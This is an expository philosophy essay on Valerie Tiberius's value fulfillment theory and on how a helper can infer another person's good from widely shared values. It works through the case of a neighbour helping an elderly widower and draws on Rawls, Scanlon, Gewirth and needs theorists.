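# Judging what is good for a person from stable, widely shared values, and the limits of doing so

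## The problem of helping someone whose life you only partly know

In philosophy, well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Friends, doctors and public officials have to judge other people's well-being, usually with less information than they would like. One way is to start from values that nearly everyone holds, such as health, friendship and security, and reason from them to what is probably good for the particular person. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius proposed this method in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (2014), as part of a wider theory of well-being.

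Suppose Ruth wants to help Martin, the widower in the flat above hers. They have talked on the stairs perhaps a dozen times. She knows he had a hip operation in the spring, and that he used to go out on Thursday evenings with a folder of sheet music but no longer does. She has one free evening a week. She could cook for him, drive him to wherever he went on Thursdays, write to his daughter abroad, or leave him alone. She doesn't know enough about him to tell which of these he would welcome and which he would find a nuisance.

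### What the helper is trying to improve

A helper, meaning anyone who tries to assess or improve another person's well-being, is concerned with how good that person's life is for them, not with how admirable they are. Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, illustrates the difference with Korva, a student who loves meat and has just studied the ethics of factory farming. Heathwood stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against buying the meat. If Korva gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, grows distant from friends and family who tease her about it, and eats badly enough to harm her health. If she keeps eating it, she seldom thinks about the matter again and feels good about her life. Giving up meat would therefore make her life morally better but worse for her.

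Heathwood treats meaning and excellence the same way. Mastering the jazz trombone may make a person's life more excellent while somewhat reducing their well-being. So Ruth may value choral singing highly, but her question is whether it is good for Martin.

### What each theory would have her find out

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On that view, Ruth needs to know how Martin's days feel to him and whether company or a hot meal would make them more pleasant. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people the experiences they most valued without their knowing they were plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a brief appeal to this case is not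 enough to dismiss hedonism. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe matter for reasons other than pleasure, so the common reaction to the machine may have a hedonist explanation.

Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Ruth can learn some of what Martin wants from what he says and does. Economists took up such theories for a similar reason, since choices reveal preferences and pleasures are hard to measure. But momentary desires are a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry adolescent who wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother for keeping him from a nightclub. Many desire theorists therefore consider a person's desires over a whole life, and some give priority to desires about its overall shape. Even these versions have trouble with the case of an orphan monk who has lived a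 sheltered life of religious training since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either and chooses to stay, even though he might be better off leaving.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, Ruth would check which of these Martin lacks, and would not strictly need to ask him whether he cares about them. Peter Railton objects that a person's good must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware, because otherwise it would be alien to the person it is supposed to benefit.

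Tiberius sees a trade-off in these disputes. Tying well-being closely to a person's actual psychology makes it look less like an ideal worth aiming at, but moving it further away makes it less obvious why that person should care about it. Idealized theories are meant to avoid both problems by defining well-being through an improved version of the person's own outlook, such as what they would want if they were fully informed and rational. Ruth would then have to work out what Martin would want if he knew everything relevant about his options. Some philosophers doubt that being fully informed improves a person's outlook enough. John Rawls imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and readers still disagree about whether that life is the best one for her.

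### Valuing and preferring

Tiberius's own theory is also an idealized one, but it is based on values instead of desires. To value something, in her sense, is to be motivated toward it, to respond to it emotionally, and to judge that it bears on how one's life is going. Someone who values being a parent makes plans that include her child, feels disappointed when she misses the child's recital, and considers how she has done as a parent when she judges how her life is going. In a complete value, the motivation, emotion and judgment agree, but often they don't. Martin, for example, may believe that his old church matters to him but feel nothing when he misses a service.

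A preference can exist without any of this. Martin may prefer the window seat on the bus and lose that preference next week without being any worse off. Values last longer, involve more feeling, and can be supported or challenged by reasons. We can sensibly ask whether something is worth valuing, but the question makes very little sense for window seats. Jason Raibley, who defends a related theory, adds in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) that people identify with their values, taking them to represent who they are and want to be and treating them as justifying what they do. He also denies that anyone really values a thing whose true nature they do not know. Raibley uses the distinction between values and preferences against simpler desire theories, many of which imply that satisfying an urge to knock down icicles benefits a person just as much as realizing their most central concerns.

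A neighbour has to judge whether what she sees and hears reflects a person's values or only his preferences. If Martin turns down a lift on one wet Thursday, Ruth has learned a preference. She has probably learned something about what he values if he sang every week for thirty years and goes quiet when the subject comes up.

Conflicts between judgement and feeling are harder to interpret. A reviewer of Tiberius's 2018 book on the theory in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found her account ambiguous on this point. Martin's lack of feeling about the church might show that he does not really value it, or he might sincerely value it but have feelings that get in the way. In the first case, a friend would encourage him to give up the church; in the second, a friend would help him return to it.

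### The value fulfillment theory

According to the value fulfillment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they pursue and fulfil values that suit them emotionally, that fit together in one life, and that they see as making their life go well. Tiberius and Colin DeYoung stress in a 2022 article, which Tiberius summarizes in *Books & Papers*, that each person may have their own list of intrinsic goods. This is the main difference from an objective list.

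Because Tiberius requires values to be suitable, she can hold that people make mistakes about their own good without judging them by an outside standard. Her example is a person with anorexia nervosa who values thinness. Thinness conflicts with the person's other values, including physical and mental health, and with staying alive, which is necessary to fulfil any value.

A person fulfills a value by succeeding by its standards while still caring about them. Most of these standards do not depend on what the person believes, so Martin could think he was a good father and be wrong. He could also reach a goal after he had stopped caring about it, but that would not count for much. The standards can change even when the value does not. In an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, Tiberius recommended that people adapt how things matter to them as they age, since they are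 unlikely to change the basic things that matter. A singer who values music but can no longer stand through a concert might still fulfill that value by singing seated.

The final measure is a person's total fulfillment over time, across all their values. Tiberius imagines Bob, who values his work and his family but is short of time for both. She argues that he may get more fulfillment in total from moderate success at each than from giving everything to one, and that he would be unlikely to make great progress at work anyway if he abandoned his family, because constant work brings diminishing returns and would harm his health and reduce his enjoyment.

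Tiberius describes a set of lives that are roughly equal in value fulfillment, rather than one best life, because the units of fulfillment are large and a person can organize the same values successfully in more than one way. Someone starting out might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. Twenty years of practising law changes that set, and having children changes it again.

The Notre Dame reviewer raised two difficulties for the theory as a whole. The first is about self-sacrifice. Tiberius wants to be able to say that Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change, sacrifices her well-being, because she gives up long-term fulfillment for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer replies that if the cause matters that much to Dahlia, devotion to it may be the most fulfilling life open to her, and then it is unclear what she has sacrificed.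 The second difficulty is that a severely depressed person may find value in nothing. Tiberius holds that such a life goes badly, but the theory seems unable to explain why if well-being depends on a person's values and this person has none. This difficulty is more serious for a helper. Ruth cannot rule out that Martin stayed in on Thursdays because he had stopped caring about anything, and in that case he may need help more than ever.

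Raibley and Tiberius give the latest statement of the theory in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. A University of Kansas news item of April 2026, *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, describes their central claim that the most essential building block of well-being is having personal values and realizing them through one's own agency. On this view, it is good for people to care about things in an unconflicted way, with motivation, judgement and feeling in agreement. The theory is less new than the headline suggests, since Raibley himself dates the first explicit formulations of the values-based approach to 2010. The emphasis on agency limits what a helper can do. For example, Ruth can drive Martin to a rehearsal but can't do the singing for him.

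### Four things a helper may not know

Tiberius lists four matters on which a helper may be ignorant or mistaken. With Martin's case filled in, they are these:

1. What a good life is for the person in broad terms. Ruth does not know whether music, family, faith or something else is at the centre of Martin's life.
2. What form that life would take. If it is music, it might mean the choir, or a piano, or teaching the child downstairs.
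3. What changes would bring it about. He may need a lift, or physiotherapy, or an apology from the choirmaster.
4. Which changes the person can make. Martin may be past climbing the steps of the rehearsal hall, or too proud to accept a lift.

A helper can know what a person values without knowing how that person could best realize those values. Tiberius describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. A friend could identify both values correctly and still not know whether another art would suit Jane better, or whether she could bring herself to take it up. Tiberius adds that nobody knows all this perfectly, not even the person being helped. She advises helpers to learn more, rely on conservative assumptions about what almost everyone values, and be cautious.

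The Notre Dame reviewer rightly points out that such problems arise for any conception of well-being, but idealized theories make them worse. A hedonist in Ruth's position has to guess at Martin's feelings, but the feelings exist and he can report them. If his good depends on what he would want with full information, it depends on how he would react in a condition no human being has ever been in, so Ruth can't ask him about those reactions or observe them. Raibley raises a related problem for Rawls, who identified the ideal life with the one a person would prefer if fully informed and fully rational. Preferences change with age for reasons that have nothing to do with information, so it is unclear whether the preferences that count are those the person would have at 18, 50 or 85.

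Raibley also doubts that a person's second-best life would look much like the ideal one. Several very good lives may differ from it in almost every concrete detail. So a helper who correctly pictured the ideal life might still not know which small changes would be improvements. If Martin's best possible life is abroad with his daughter, giving up his flat without joining her would not give him half the benefit.

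Tiberius concedes that her own theory also has this problem and in some ways makes it worse, since the helper now faces a whole set of best lives that keeps changing. She therefore seeks only guidance on which changes would improve a life, without a detailed picture of the ideal. Ruth should ask what Martin cares about most, how he is doing by those standards, and whether his present situation is likely to keep fulfilling his values. This makes her task easier, but asking whether Martin's values suit him over the long run still means asking about an ideal she has no way to inspect.

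### Constituents and evidence

Much of what a helper can find out is evidence that well-being is present or likely, rather than a constituent of well-being itself. Heathwood draws a closely related distinction between what is basically good for a person and what is good derivatively, through some connection with what is basically good. The connection is often causal, as when a sip of coffee causes a pleasant taste, but a thing can also be good as a sign. A negative medical test is good to get because it indicates health, although the result does not make anyone healthier.

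To tell the two apart, Heathwood imagines a person getting the thing without its usual effects and accompaniments, and asks whether it still seems good for them. A lottery win fails this test because it doesn't seem good for someone who immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment. A hug also fails, because it doesn't seem good for someone who wants to be left alone and has it forced on them.

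Philosophers disagree about whether some familiar goods are themselves part of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that health might be, while Heathwood would remove it from the list of basic goods. *Happiness is not Well-Being* (Raibley, 2011) examines the proposal that a person's deep happiness can serve as a "proxy" for their well-being, close to it in degree but not the same thing. Desires, too, can either make something good for a person or indicate that it is. Company may be good for Martin because he wants it. Or it may be good for him regardless, and the fact that he would want it if he knew more is only evidence of this. In the second case, as the Stanford entry observes, the theory is really an objective list theory with a method for discovering what is on the list.

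Ruth can often act without settling any of this. A working hip is good for Martin whether health is part of his well-being or only useful for things like climbing the stairs, and rival theories agree on many similar cases. But she needs to distinguish what makes something good for Martin from evidence that it is good for him. On the value fulfillment theory, friendship is good for Martin because of his own relationship to it, not because of human attitudes in general. The fact that almost everyone values friendship is good evidence that Martin does too, but he could be an exception.

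## The inference from common values to one person's good

Tiberius's advice to helpers relies on evidence of this kind. Someone who knows little about Martin may still know a good deal about people, and Tiberius thinks this general knowledge is often enough to act on.

### Three guidelines for helpers

Tiberius's three guidelines in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* are to learn more, to assume conservatively and to be cautious.

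Ruth can learn more about Martin himself, for example by asking where he used to go on Thursdays. She can also learn about people in general, including which clues tend to reveal what a person really values and how far people can change course in life. That would help her interpret what Martin tells her and what he avoids talking about.

Where a helper has not yet found out what Martin values, she can assume that he values what most people do. Tiberius's examples are health, pleasure, close family ties, friendship, comfort and security. Society approves of these values, people tend to keep them, and they are abstract enough to leave open how a person fulfills them. Tiberius concludes that they are likely to be part of any of the best lives a person could live. The list is illustrative, and elsewhere in the article she includes meaningful work and leaves out comfort and security. She also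 adds values that other values depend on. Her heuristic is to pay attention to these basic values, and she warns helpers not to underestimate how useful it is.

Common values guide helpers best when people are ill, in pain or without basic resources. Relieving these conditions helps a great deal, and a doctor can set a broken wrist without knowing whether the patient plays the violin or bakes bread. Tiberius thinks there are easy ways to help more fortunate people too, because often the best thing to do is to help them with projects they value. But a helper has to know what those projects are. The common values give Ruth a reason to cook for Martin when his hip is bad and to offer him some company, but she can't work out from them what to do about the sheet music.

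The advice to be cautious applies even to confident helpers. Tiberius pointed out in a 2013 University of Oxford talk, *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*, that helpers do not necessarily know more about a person's ideal self than the person does. One way to be cautious is to choose help that the person can easily refuse. If Martin doesn't want a casserole, he can say so and little is lost, but Ruth cannot take back a letter to his daughter once she has sent it.

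Tiberius returned to the helper's ignorance in her 2018 book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*. She calls it the "informational challenge", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A large part of the difficulty is what she calls egocentric bias. Matthews (2019) reports in *Values as Stars to Steer By* that Tiberius thinks people who try to imagine another person's situation usually imagine being themselves in different circumstances, rather than being the other person. She recommends humility, including a readiness to question one's assumptions about what other people are like. In her own summary of the book, Tiberius advises friends to attend to how a person's values fit together, what the person counts as success, and how things could change for them over time.

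A helper who relies on common values can also easily fall into egocentric bias and mistake her own values for everyone's. Keeping the list of common values short and conservative gives some protection. If Ruth loves singing, she may be tempted to assume that Martin misses it, but singing would not be on the list because it isn't something almost everyone values.

### The argument in four steps

Tiberius gives her reasoning in a few sentences and does not number the steps. The following is a reconstruction, not her own wording:

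1. Almost everyone holds these values.
2. The values are stable, so the person will probably still hold them when the help takes effect.
3. The values are abstract, so they fit many ways of living and probably figure in any of the person's best lives.
4. What figures in all of a person's best lives is good evidence of what would benefit that person.

It follows that helping someone do better by these values will probably benefit them.

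The claim that almost everyone holds these values is about people in general, but helpers do not meet people at random. Ruth noticed Martin because he had stopped going out, and people who have stopped going out are probably more likely than most to no longer care for company. She does not know how common the value is among people like Martin, and her inference depends on that.

Tiberius could reply that most people who need help still value what they lack. Hospital patients presumably care about health at least as much as anyone else. This reply is good for illness, poverty and loneliness but poor for severe depression, where the person may have stopped valuing things altogether. A helper who sees signs of depression should therefore not rely much on what most people value.

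The claim is also easier to defend if "holding" a value does not require the complete pattern of motivation, emotion and judgment. More people probably judge that their health matters than consistently act and feel as though it does. Surveys can show how common the judgment is, but they are less useful for measuring the motivation and emotion.

The inference assumes that the person's values are stable. Tiberius herself says that having children profoundly changes people's values, and a bereavement or a serious illness might have a similar effect. People often need help at these times, so a helper may be relying on their values when those values are least stable.

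But new parents usually still value health and friendship. They have acquired a new value and have less time for the old ones. This fits Tiberius's remarks about ageing in her interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association. Ruth can therefore expect Martin to value friendship next year, but she can't assume it will matter to him as much, or in the same way, as it did when his wife was alive.

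How long a man's values need to stay stable depends on what someone plans to do for him. If she cooks for him tonight, he only has to still care about a hot meal this evening, but if she persuades him to move abroad to be near his daughter, his attachment to family has to last for years.

Stability also matters to Tiberius apart from its use in prediction, because success counts only while the person still cares about the value. A value that someone soon drops can therefore contribute little to their life.

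**The values are abstract and probably figure in any of the person's best lives.** In the interview, Tiberius gives the example of music. One person thinks fulfilling this value means playing an instrument at a high level, while another thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. If arthritis stopped Martin from playing the piano, he could still have music in his life.

A value can fit many of the lives open to a person and still be missing from the best ones. A surgeon may value security but find her work in war zones far more fulfilling than anything she could do at home, so her best lives may all be dangerous. A value can also be common and stable without suiting the person who holds it. In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2023) quotes Tiberius's requirement that appropriate values be "emotionally, motivationally,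 and cognitively suited to a person".

The best reply is that the surgeon already values security and will probably continue to. Because security is an abstract value, she can usually find a form of it that fits her work, such as savings, colleagues she can depend on, or a home to return to. Without any of these, she would lose some fulfillment and gain nothing. Tiberius reasons similarly about Bob's work and family.

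This makes it likely, though not certain, that a common value has some place in a person's best lives. But the more things Ruth counts as security, the less she learns about Martin from the fact that he values it.

If something is part of all of someone's best lives, that is good evidence that it would benefit them, but more of it may not help them now. Suppose friendship is part of every one of Martin's best lives. Another friend might still do nothing for him this month if he already has as many friends as he wants. Tiberius avoids assuming that more would help by having helpers ask how well a person is doing by their values before they ask what to change. So Ruth should look for a value by which Martin is doing badly.

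Raibley's doubts about second-best lives are harder to assess. They are a serious problem for concrete ingredients of a good life, such as a move abroad, but less serious for abstract values, since less pain or a reliable friend would improve most of the lives Martin might be leading. There are exceptions, such as a reliable friend who introduces him to gambling, so the premise claims only good evidence of a benefit.

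A critic might add that some things, probably including paying taxes, belong to all of a person's best lives without making those lives any better. But on Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well because they fulfill their values, so fulfilling values that suit the person helps make their life good.

### What social approval adds

Tiberius puts social approval first among the features of common values, but it doesn't appear in the four steps, and she doesn't explain what it contributes. Approval might make a value easier to fulfill, but it might also just lead more people to say they hold it.

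Some evidence suggests that social approval makes values easier to fulfill. *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors*, an analysis of more than 100,000 Finnish web-survey responses, summarizes earlier research suggesting that people who share their social group's priorities have higher subjective well-being (they feel better and are more satisfied with their lives). The people around them support them in acting on their values, and shared values are good for relationships. People whose values conflict with social norms may find it harder to act on those values.

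Widely approved values can be easier to fulfill because institutions support them. When Martin's wife was dying, the hospital had visiting hours and his employer gave him leave. Few institutions make similar arrangements for a man who mainly values solitude. Tiberius told the Alumni Association that appropriate values must be ones people can fulfill in their circumstances. Approval of a value is therefore some evidence that it could have a place in a person's best lives.

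The same research summary notes that people can find it hard to tell their own values from social expectations. Martin may say that family matters to him because that is what people say, and he may even believe it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of people value close family ties. If a neighbour asked, 99% of those who value them would say so, but so would 80% of those who don't. If Martin tells Ruth that family matters to him, the probability that he values it rises only from 95% to about 96%. If he says that it doesn't, the probability falls to about 49%. When society strongly approves of a value, a helper learns much more from hearing someone deny holding it than from hearing someone profess it.

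So approval is better evidence that people can fulfill a value than that they hold it. But a society with unjust norms may make it easy for people to fulfill values that are bad for them.

### How the method differs from an objective list

A helper who goes through a list of health, friendship and security may look like an objective list theorist. The two would often give the same advice, but they disagree about why it is good advice. For Tiberius, friendship is good for Martin because of his own relation to it, and the list only helps Ruth guess what that relation is.

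Tiberius's method also resembles eudaimonism, the view that people live well by fulfilling their human nature. Eudaimonists identify that nature largely by looking at what is normal for the species. Tiberius too wants helpers to learn about human nature, but only so that they can make reasonable assumptions about individuals. In her view, the fact that human beings normally value health does not explain why health is good for Martin.

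The three views disagree about exceptions. Suppose a woman, Agnes, has lived alone for forty years, does not value friendship, and would not value it in any of the best lives open to her. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good must say that she is missing something. A eudaimonist may agree, arguing that human beings are social animals. Tiberius would say that it was reasonable to assume Agnes valued friendship, but that the assumption was wrong. According to the Notre Dame reviewer, Tiberius also concedes that a life spent counting blades of grass could, under certain conditions, go well for the person who lived it.

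The difference also affects how helpers talk to people. In *Helping Friends*, a blog post that accompanied the 2014 article, Tiberius describes Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. She warns that a friend who appeals to objective values unconnected to Liam's desires may sound condescending or insensitive. She suggests that his friends might instead talk to him about how the relationship affects his ability to get what matters to him.

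An objective list theorist might answer that Tiberius still relies on the list, because her theory allows a person's best lives to include values the person does not hold yet. If Agnes shows no interest in friends, a determined helper can always say that she would come to value them, and then nothing Agnes says or does will count against the list.

Tiberius can limit this move, because she allows criticism of a person's values only from within that person's own system of values. The helper would have to point to something Agnes already cares about, or to feelings she already has, and explain how friendship would fit with it. A helper who finds neither should accept that Agnes is an exception. This does constrain the helper, but less than it first appears, since most people have enough different feelings that a determined helper can find one to appeal to.

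### When particular knowledge overrides the default

Common values are only evidence about the individual, so a helper should stop relying on them when she has better evidence. Suppose Martin tells Ruth that he broke off contact with his daughter after years of cruelty. Almost everyone still values close family ties, but that no longer gives Ruth a reason to write to the daughter.

Tiberius gives the example of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church completely rejects his sexual identity. A friend might assume that Joe wants a satisfying romantic relationship, as most people do, and urge him to join a different church. But Tiberius asks what would follow if Joe did not care much about romantic relationships. The advice might also convince him that his friend does not understand what his religion means to him, and he would then lose one of the few people he can talk to about the problem.

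Most of what a helper learns is less decisive than this and should only partly change her mind. Suppose that 95% of people value company, and that one in ten of them would turn down three invitations in a row because they were tired, in pain or shy. Among people who do not value company, eight in ten would turn down all three. If Martin turns down three invitations, the probability that he values company falls from 95% to about 70%. Ruth should be less sure than before, but he would probably still like company at some point.

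Suppose he adds that he is happier alone, and that someone who does not value company is also eight times as likely to say this as someone who does. If the remark is separate evidence, and not just a polite excuse for the refusals, the probability falls to about 23%. Ruth should then stop inviting him and perhaps tell him he can knock if he needs anything.

She can also go wrong by trusting her impressions of Martin too much. She may think he sounds lonely because she would be lonely in his place. Such an impression feels like knowledge about him but may be less reliable than a general assumption about what people value, so she should check it before acting on it.

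### Relying on several values at once

A helper who can safely assume that a person holds each of several values cannot always assume that the person holds all of them. Take health, friendship, family ties, comfort and security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of people hold each of these values, and that holding one makes a person neither more nor less likely to hold another. The probability that Martin holds all five is then

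0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

or about 77%. Out of 1,000 people, about 774 would hold all five values, 204 would lack exactly one, 21 would lack two, and one would lack three or more. Nearly a quarter of people would therefore be an exception in some way, though usually in only one. With ten such values, only about 60% of people would hold them all. For Ruth to be 95% sure that Martin holds all five, about 99% of people would have to hold each one.

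The values are probably not independent. If people who lack one value tend to lack others too, more people hold all five than if the values were independent. When 95% of people hold each value, the share who hold all five is between 75%, if nobody lacks more than one, and 95%, if the same people lack all five.

This matters less when Ruth only wants a rough idea of how Martin is doing. On average, a person would hold 4.75 of the five values, so a judgment based on all five will usually be wrong about at most one. It matters more when she makes a plan that depends on every assumption being right. She might encourage Martin to move into a supervised flat near his daughter, where he would be safer and more comfortable, with a nurse on call and other people to talk to. If family is the one value on the list he doesn't hold, the plan could be a mistake. Offering him a lift to a physiotherapy appointment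 mainly assumes that he values his health, and he can easily say no.

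## Values that are conditions for other values

A lift to the physiotherapist could benefit Martin even if he did not value his health. With a working hip he could climb to the rehearsal hall, kneel in church or travel to see his daughter, and Ruth can see that the hip would be useful without knowing which of these he cares about. She is now relying on what almost any set of values would require, rather than on what almost everyone values.

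This way of reasoning can work even for people who do not share the common values. Agnes, who has lived alone for forty years and wants no friends, still needs money, reasonable eyesight and a door that locks to keep living as she does. So she would probably want to know if her lock was broken.

Tiberius claims in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that values related to other values in fundamental ways will be stable and will suit a person emotionally over the long term. She gives no argument for this, but one is that a person can drop a hobby without disturbing much else, whereas if Martin stopped looking after his health, he would find most of his other plans harder to carry out, including whatever he takes up next.

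### Four relations between values

Tiberius mentions four ways one value can be related to another. The simplest is as a means to an end. A person might value running marathons largely as a means to health and fitness. If her knees give out, she can swim instead and lose little, so a friend who knows why she ran can help her find a substitute.

One value can also be part of another, more abstract one, as when someone values playing the piano as a way of valuing music. Playing is the form music takes in this person's life, rather than a means to it. This makes substitutes harder to find: a pianist who loses the use of her hands may not feel that listening to records is another form of the same value.

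A necessary condition, such as health, neither produces the other value nor forms part of it. Martin could have a perfect hip and still sit at home, but if his health gets bad enough, he will have to stop singing and doing most other things. Few conditions are strictly necessary. Staying alive is necessary for nearly everything a person might want to do, but poor health usually makes other values harder to fulfill without ruling them out. Below, "condition" covers both cases.

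The last relation is justification, and Tiberius's example is psychological happiness. She says little about it, but she seems to mean that people cite happiness to explain why they care about other things. If someone asked Martin why he sang every week for thirty years, he might answer that it made him happy, and nobody would then ask why he wanted to be happy. A value that justifies many others would be hard to give up. But happiness is not a condition for pursuing them, since unhappy people finish novels and bring up children.

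Happiness may justify fewer of a person's values than this suggests. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, agrees that enjoyment is a good reason for listening to music. But he might also say that he works hard at philosophy because he thinks it is worthwhile, and someone who campaigns to save Venice is normally concerned about Venice rather than their own happiness. A helper who assumes that a person values everything for the sake of happiness may therefore offer the wrong substitute. Ruth might find that a weekly card game cheered Martin up as much as the choir did, but he might still feel that he had lost something important.

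The same thing can relate differently to different people's values. Scanlon imagines a misanthrope who cares nothing for his friends, although they are devoted to him. He gets the practical help that friends give but misses the goods that come from being a friend to someone. For him, other people are at most a means or a condition, while for most people friendship is also valuable in itself. So if Ruth carries Martin's shopping upstairs, he benefits whether or not he values friendship, but if he doesn't value it, he may not benefit from her staying for tea.

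### Thinness, health and staying alive

In Tiberius's anorexia case, thinness conflicts with both health and staying alive, but in different ways. The conflict with health doesn't by itself show that thinness should give way, because people often accept less of one thing they value to have more of another, as Bob does with his work and family.

The conflict between pursuing thinness and staying alive is harder to dismiss. Someone who pursues thinness far enough will become unable to pursue anything else, and eventually even thinness. A friend can make this argument without claiming that health is more important than being thin, because the person only has to care about something that takes time, such as finishing a degree or seeing a younger sister grow up.

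The argument is strongest when the danger is greatest, and it gives no reason to object to a dancer who watches her weight and stays well. It also depends on the person having other values. If the illness has left her caring about almost nothing except being thin, a friend can still say that a life with more in it would be more fulfilling, but the friend is then appealing to values she could have rather than ones she has now.

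### Primary goods and basic needs

Political philosophers had looked for conditions of this kind long before Tiberius, mainly to decide what a society owes its members. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own abilities, social position or aims. To give them a basis for choosing, Rawls assumed that they want primary goods, things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. His list of social primary goods includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

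The people in Rawls's thought experiment know as little about their own aims as Ruth knows about Martin's, and they solve the problem in a similar way, by choosing what would be useful for most aims. But most primary goods are all-purpose means. More money helps with many plans but isn't necessary for all of them, and a monk who has taken a vow of poverty may not want any. Rawls answered that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want, which is close to Tiberius's advice to offer help that people can refuse.

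In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, because they are conditions of acting successfully at all. By "well-being" he meant roughly the abilities and circumstances a person needs in order to act, which is narrower than how well a life goes. He then argued that agents must claim rights to these conditions. In his next step, as Wisniewski (2011) explains in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, each person must respect the same rights in others because all people are equally agents. A helper can use Gewirth's starting point without accepting his conclusion about rights. Martin needs some freedom and strength for whatever he wants to do, even if that need alone gives him no claim on anyone.

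In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue made a similar argument about rights. He called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it, and he included physical security, subsistence and some liberties. A person who can expect a beating for attending a meeting does not really enjoy a right of assembly. Something similar is true of values. If Martin is afraid to walk home after dark, a place in the choir is of little use to him.

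Len Doyal and Ian Gough reduced the list of universal needs to two, physical health and autonomy, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). People who lack either are seriously limited in what they can do in any society. In later work, Gough distinguishes these universal needs from the things that satisfy them, which usually depend on institutions and cultures. The distinction helps with an objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that it seems hopeless to look for one list that applies to everybody. Members of a Bedouin tribe may claim to need camels, while young New Yorkers may claim to need good internet access and reliable public transport. On Gough's view, camels and trains might both satisfy the same need.

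But a list that covers both camels and trains gives a helper little idea of what to provide. Soper, in a review with the same title as the book, *A Theory of Human Need*, writes that such a list needs some empirical content to be politically useful, but that the more content it has, the greater the risk of presenting one culture's idea of a good life as an objective need. Soper praises Doyal and Gough for recognizing this dilemma and trying to solve it.

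Asking people what they need will not always produce the kind of list philosophers want, either. Pölzler's *Broad, subjective, relative* describes the ordinary concept of basic needs in those three words. If that is right, Martin may mention singing before his hip when someone asks him what he needs. She would then learn more about what he values than about the conditions for it, although she might well prefer that.

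### Fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* (2007) examines how one advantage or disadvantage leads to others in practice. They use Amartya Sen's term "functioning" for something a person is or does, such as being in good health or taking part in social life. They call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to secure or improve other functionings, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it tends to cause further disadvantages.

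A functioning can be fertile without being necessary for anything. People can find jobs without friends, but friends often hear about vacancies, lend money and notice when someone is ill. So Wolff and de-Shalit's idea covers many things that a strict test of necessity would leave out. Its disadvantage is that nobody can tell by reflection alone which functionings are fertile, because that depends on how people live in a particular place. Being able to drive, for example, might matter much less where public transport is good.

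The two ideas are also not simply opposites. Drug addiction is corrosive because it can damage a person's health, work and friendships, but being free of addiction does not by itself give anyone a job or a friend.

A helper should look for the problem that is causing the others. Martin's stiff hip may have kept him from the choir. He then saw fewer people and walked less, and the hip became stiffer. If so, getting him walking again would help him more than a series of small kindnesses. But he might instead have stopped singing because he was grieving, and his hip might have stiffened because he stayed in. Ruth would see the same things from the stairs in either case, but physiotherapy would treat the cause only in the first.

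### The man who would go hungry for a monument

So far, it has seemed safe to provide conditions before anything else. An example in Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) seems to support this and also shows how easily the idea can be misunderstood. A man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

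Scanlon argues against subjective standards, which compare benefits to people solely by those people's own preferences, using the case of a man who prefers a monument to food. On a subjective standard, the man should have at least as strong a claim to help with the monument as to help with food, but most of us don't think he does. We seem to use an objective standard, on which some interests are more urgent than others however strongly people feel about them. Scanlon nevertheless finds the reasons for using such a standard inconclusive and possibly circular. They would be circular, for example, if we said that others must provide food because it is urgent, and then explained its urgency by saying that others must provide it.

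The intuition about claims can be explained in two ways. Food might do more for the man's well-being than the monument would, whatever he thinks. Or the monument might do more for him, but other people have no duty to provide it. A helper who wanted to justify giving him food for the sake of his well-being would need the first explanation, but the intuition is equally compatible with the second.

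The second explanation fits Scanlon's later lecture better. He argues that measures such as Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capabilities (what a person is able to do and be) are "very incomplete" from an individual's own perspective. Two people can be equal by these measures even if one has a much happier and more successful life, because the measures were designed to cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing. Scanlon adds that neither Rawls nor Sen intended to describe everything that makes a life better for the person living it.

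In *Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen holds that an expensive taste weakens a person's claim to help only if the person could have avoided it or could now unlearn it. He imagines Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen thinks equality requires subsidizing his photography. On this view, the man with the monument has a weaker claim if he could have chosen a cheaper project. If he grew up in his faith and could not abandon it, he might resemble Paul, though this would not make his claim as strong as a claim to food. People can therefore, on Cohen's view, have claims to help with a pursuit that is not a condition for anything else.

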